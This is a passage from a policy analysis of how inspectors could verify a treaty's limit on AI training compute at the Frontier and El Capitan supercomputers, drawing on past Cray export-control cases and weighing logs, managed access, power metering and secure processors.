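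A second sale shows a drawback of such controls. Cray built a $10 million machine for the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore, but India withdrew in December 1992 after a two-year dispute over safeguards. By then it had spent a similar sum developing its own supercomputer, the Param, which linked up to 256 small processors. The latest Param was 28 times as powerful as the undelivered Cray, and India could use it for nuclear work without American conditions.

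Supporters of the restrictions drew the opposite lesson. Gary Milhollin, who directed a nuclear nonproliferation group called the Wisconsin Project, said India's need to build its own machine vindicated the policy. Both views have some merit, because the controls denied India a particular machine for a few years but also encouraged it to build others that Americans could not inspect.

Usage logs were the main safeguard on a later weather supercomputer in China. The Next Platform interviewed Zaphiris Christidis, an employee IBM assigned to monitor the machine as a condition of its export licence. The logs recorded each job's running time and program name. Every three months, Christidis sorted the jobs into categories and wrote a report for the US government. He never found anything suspicious.

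He couldn't do his job just by reading a list of names, because "it's not like they are naming the files NUCLEAR_EXPLOSION.exe", as he put it. He knew the machine and its weather programs well, which probably made unusual work easier to spot. But a clean record has limited value here, because China had its own supercomputers and little reason to use an American one for secret weapons work.

Quarterly reports would be much too infrequent for a training cap. In three months at 30 per cent utilisation, El Capitan could perform about 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the draft treaty's limit. The records would need checking every few hours, or at least often enough to catch a run that can finish in 21 hours. Inspectors would also face a wider range of legitimate work than they would at a weather centre.

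### Frontier: open users and published awards

Frontier has most of what an inspector would need. Its awards are public, its records tie node-hours to named projects, and most users intend to publish. Inspectors could compare the awards, records and publications. For example, Huginn's developers published figures that imply about 100,000 node-hours. If the scheduler had recorded five times as many for the same project, inspectors could ask what the rest had produced. Some of the difference might be failed attempts, which a paper may mention only briefly.

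A workable procedure could start by giving inspectors continuous access to the scheduler records and cabinet-level power readings. Any project that used enough node-hours to pass 10^22 FLOP would declare whether it trained a model. Inspectors would read the code and rerun part of the job for each project that declared training and for a random sample of the others. They would examine every project large enough to reach 10^24 FLOP, including work under the laboratory director's discretionary allocation.

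Some projects would still need protection, such as companies' proprietary work and research that uses export-controlled data. Inspectors could examine these under managed access, an arrangement in which the host hides sensitive details but must find another way to answer the inspectors' question. For example, a company might show inspectors the part of a program that updates the model but not its chemical data.

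Frontier's many users both help and hinder verification. US officials had the same argument in the 1990s over a Cray supercomputer for university researchers in Israel. According to the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets High-Speed Computers*, Cray argued that weapons designers would not want to expose secret data on an open network. One official replied that "safeguards are impossible with such wide access." The Energy Department eventually supported the Cray sale but opposed the sale of some smaller computers, because it thought scientists could do weapons work on them with less risk of detection.

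Cray's argument is stronger for Frontier. A large training run needs a team, weeks of preparation and a lot of data, and many people at the laboratory or a university would probably know about it. Inspectors could interview some of them, and a treaty could set up a programme for whistleblowers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* describes both methods as likely to be effective. The official's objection applies more to short post-training jobs, which one researcher could run on a few nodes without attracting much attention.

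### El Capitan: classified codes and unwelcome inspectors

El Capitan has the same kinds of records, but foreign inspectors could see few of them. Even the name of a program or the length of a simulation might be classified. The codes certainly would be, and inspectors could not repeat a classified job at a neutral site. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this kind of problem a "transparency-security tradeoff" and warns that even basic facts such as location or computing capacity can reveal strategic information. Much of that information is already public for El Capitan, so the tradeoff mainly concerns its workload.

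American export officials once opposed the sale of a Cray supercomputer to Israel because of this kind of secrecy. The machine "was going into a black hole", in the words of a company official quoted in the Wisconsin Project's *Israel Gets U.S. Supercomputer for Secret Military Site*. Nobody had found a way to inspect the site, and approval became possible only after Washington raised the performance level above which a computer needed a security plan. The parties to a treaty could similarly accommodate El Capitan by raising the treaty's hardware limit, but they would then give up on knowing what the machine did.

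Managed access could at least let inspectors confirm what hardware is installed. The laboratory could remove classified data and cover screens during planned maintenance, then let inspectors count the accelerators and check their serial numbers. Seals on the cabinets and cameras facing only the cabinet doors could show whether anyone changed the hardware between visits. None of these measures would show what the machine computed after the inspectors left.

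American auditors with security clearances could read the scheduler records and codes, then certify that no prohibited training had taken place. This would protect the secrets, but China would have to trust an American certificate. The IBM arrangement in China gave the United States more assurance because the person checking the logs worked for an American company. The equivalent at El Capitan would be an auditor whom China had chosen, and Washington would almost certainly refuse.

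Measurements taken from outside the building are the most promising source of independent evidence about whether an exempt machine is doing prohibited training. A sealed meter on the electricity supply could send its readings to both governments without anyone entering the building. The readings would show when the machine was busy and perhaps a pattern of power use typical of training, but a simulation could be mistaken for training. More detailed measurements would make that error less likely but disclose more about the machine's work. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals to recover the design of a neural network, so the laboratory would reasonably fear that a fast-sampling probe might reveal something about a weapons code.

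American and Chinese specialists could use Tuolumne, El Capitan's smaller unclassified sister system, to help find an acceptable level of detail for the measurements. They could run open simulations and language-model training there, then make the measurements coarser until they could no longer tell the two apart. They could also run known training regularly to test the alarms. Nobody appears to have tried this, and classified codes might still behave differently from the open ones.

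A secure processor beside each chip might eventually let a laboratory give evidence of compliance without revealing secret work. It could compare the chip's memory with the declared job and report only whether they matched. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that developers could design and test one version in less than two years and fit it to existing chips. Expert estimates for such devices range from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility", according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board. Each side would also have to believe that the other had not hidden a way to read the secrets or falsify the result.

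Only powering the machine down would give strong assurance without exposing the codes it runs. At its 16-bit peak, El Capitan would take 6.4 hours to perform 10^24 FLOP and would use roughly 190 megawatt-hours if it drew the same power as during its benchmark run. Drawing an average of 22 kilowatts for a year would use about the same energy. If meters on every supply line showed that the machine's average draw stayed well below that level, it could not have completed a training run of that size. The limit would have to be about half as high to rule out 8-bit training.

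El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts when it is working, so this test applies only to a machine that is almost completely off. The United States would lose its stockpile simulations during a shutdown. It might accept a few days while the two governments investigated an alarm, particularly if China had to do the same with LineShine, but a long shutdown would defeat the purpose of the exemption.
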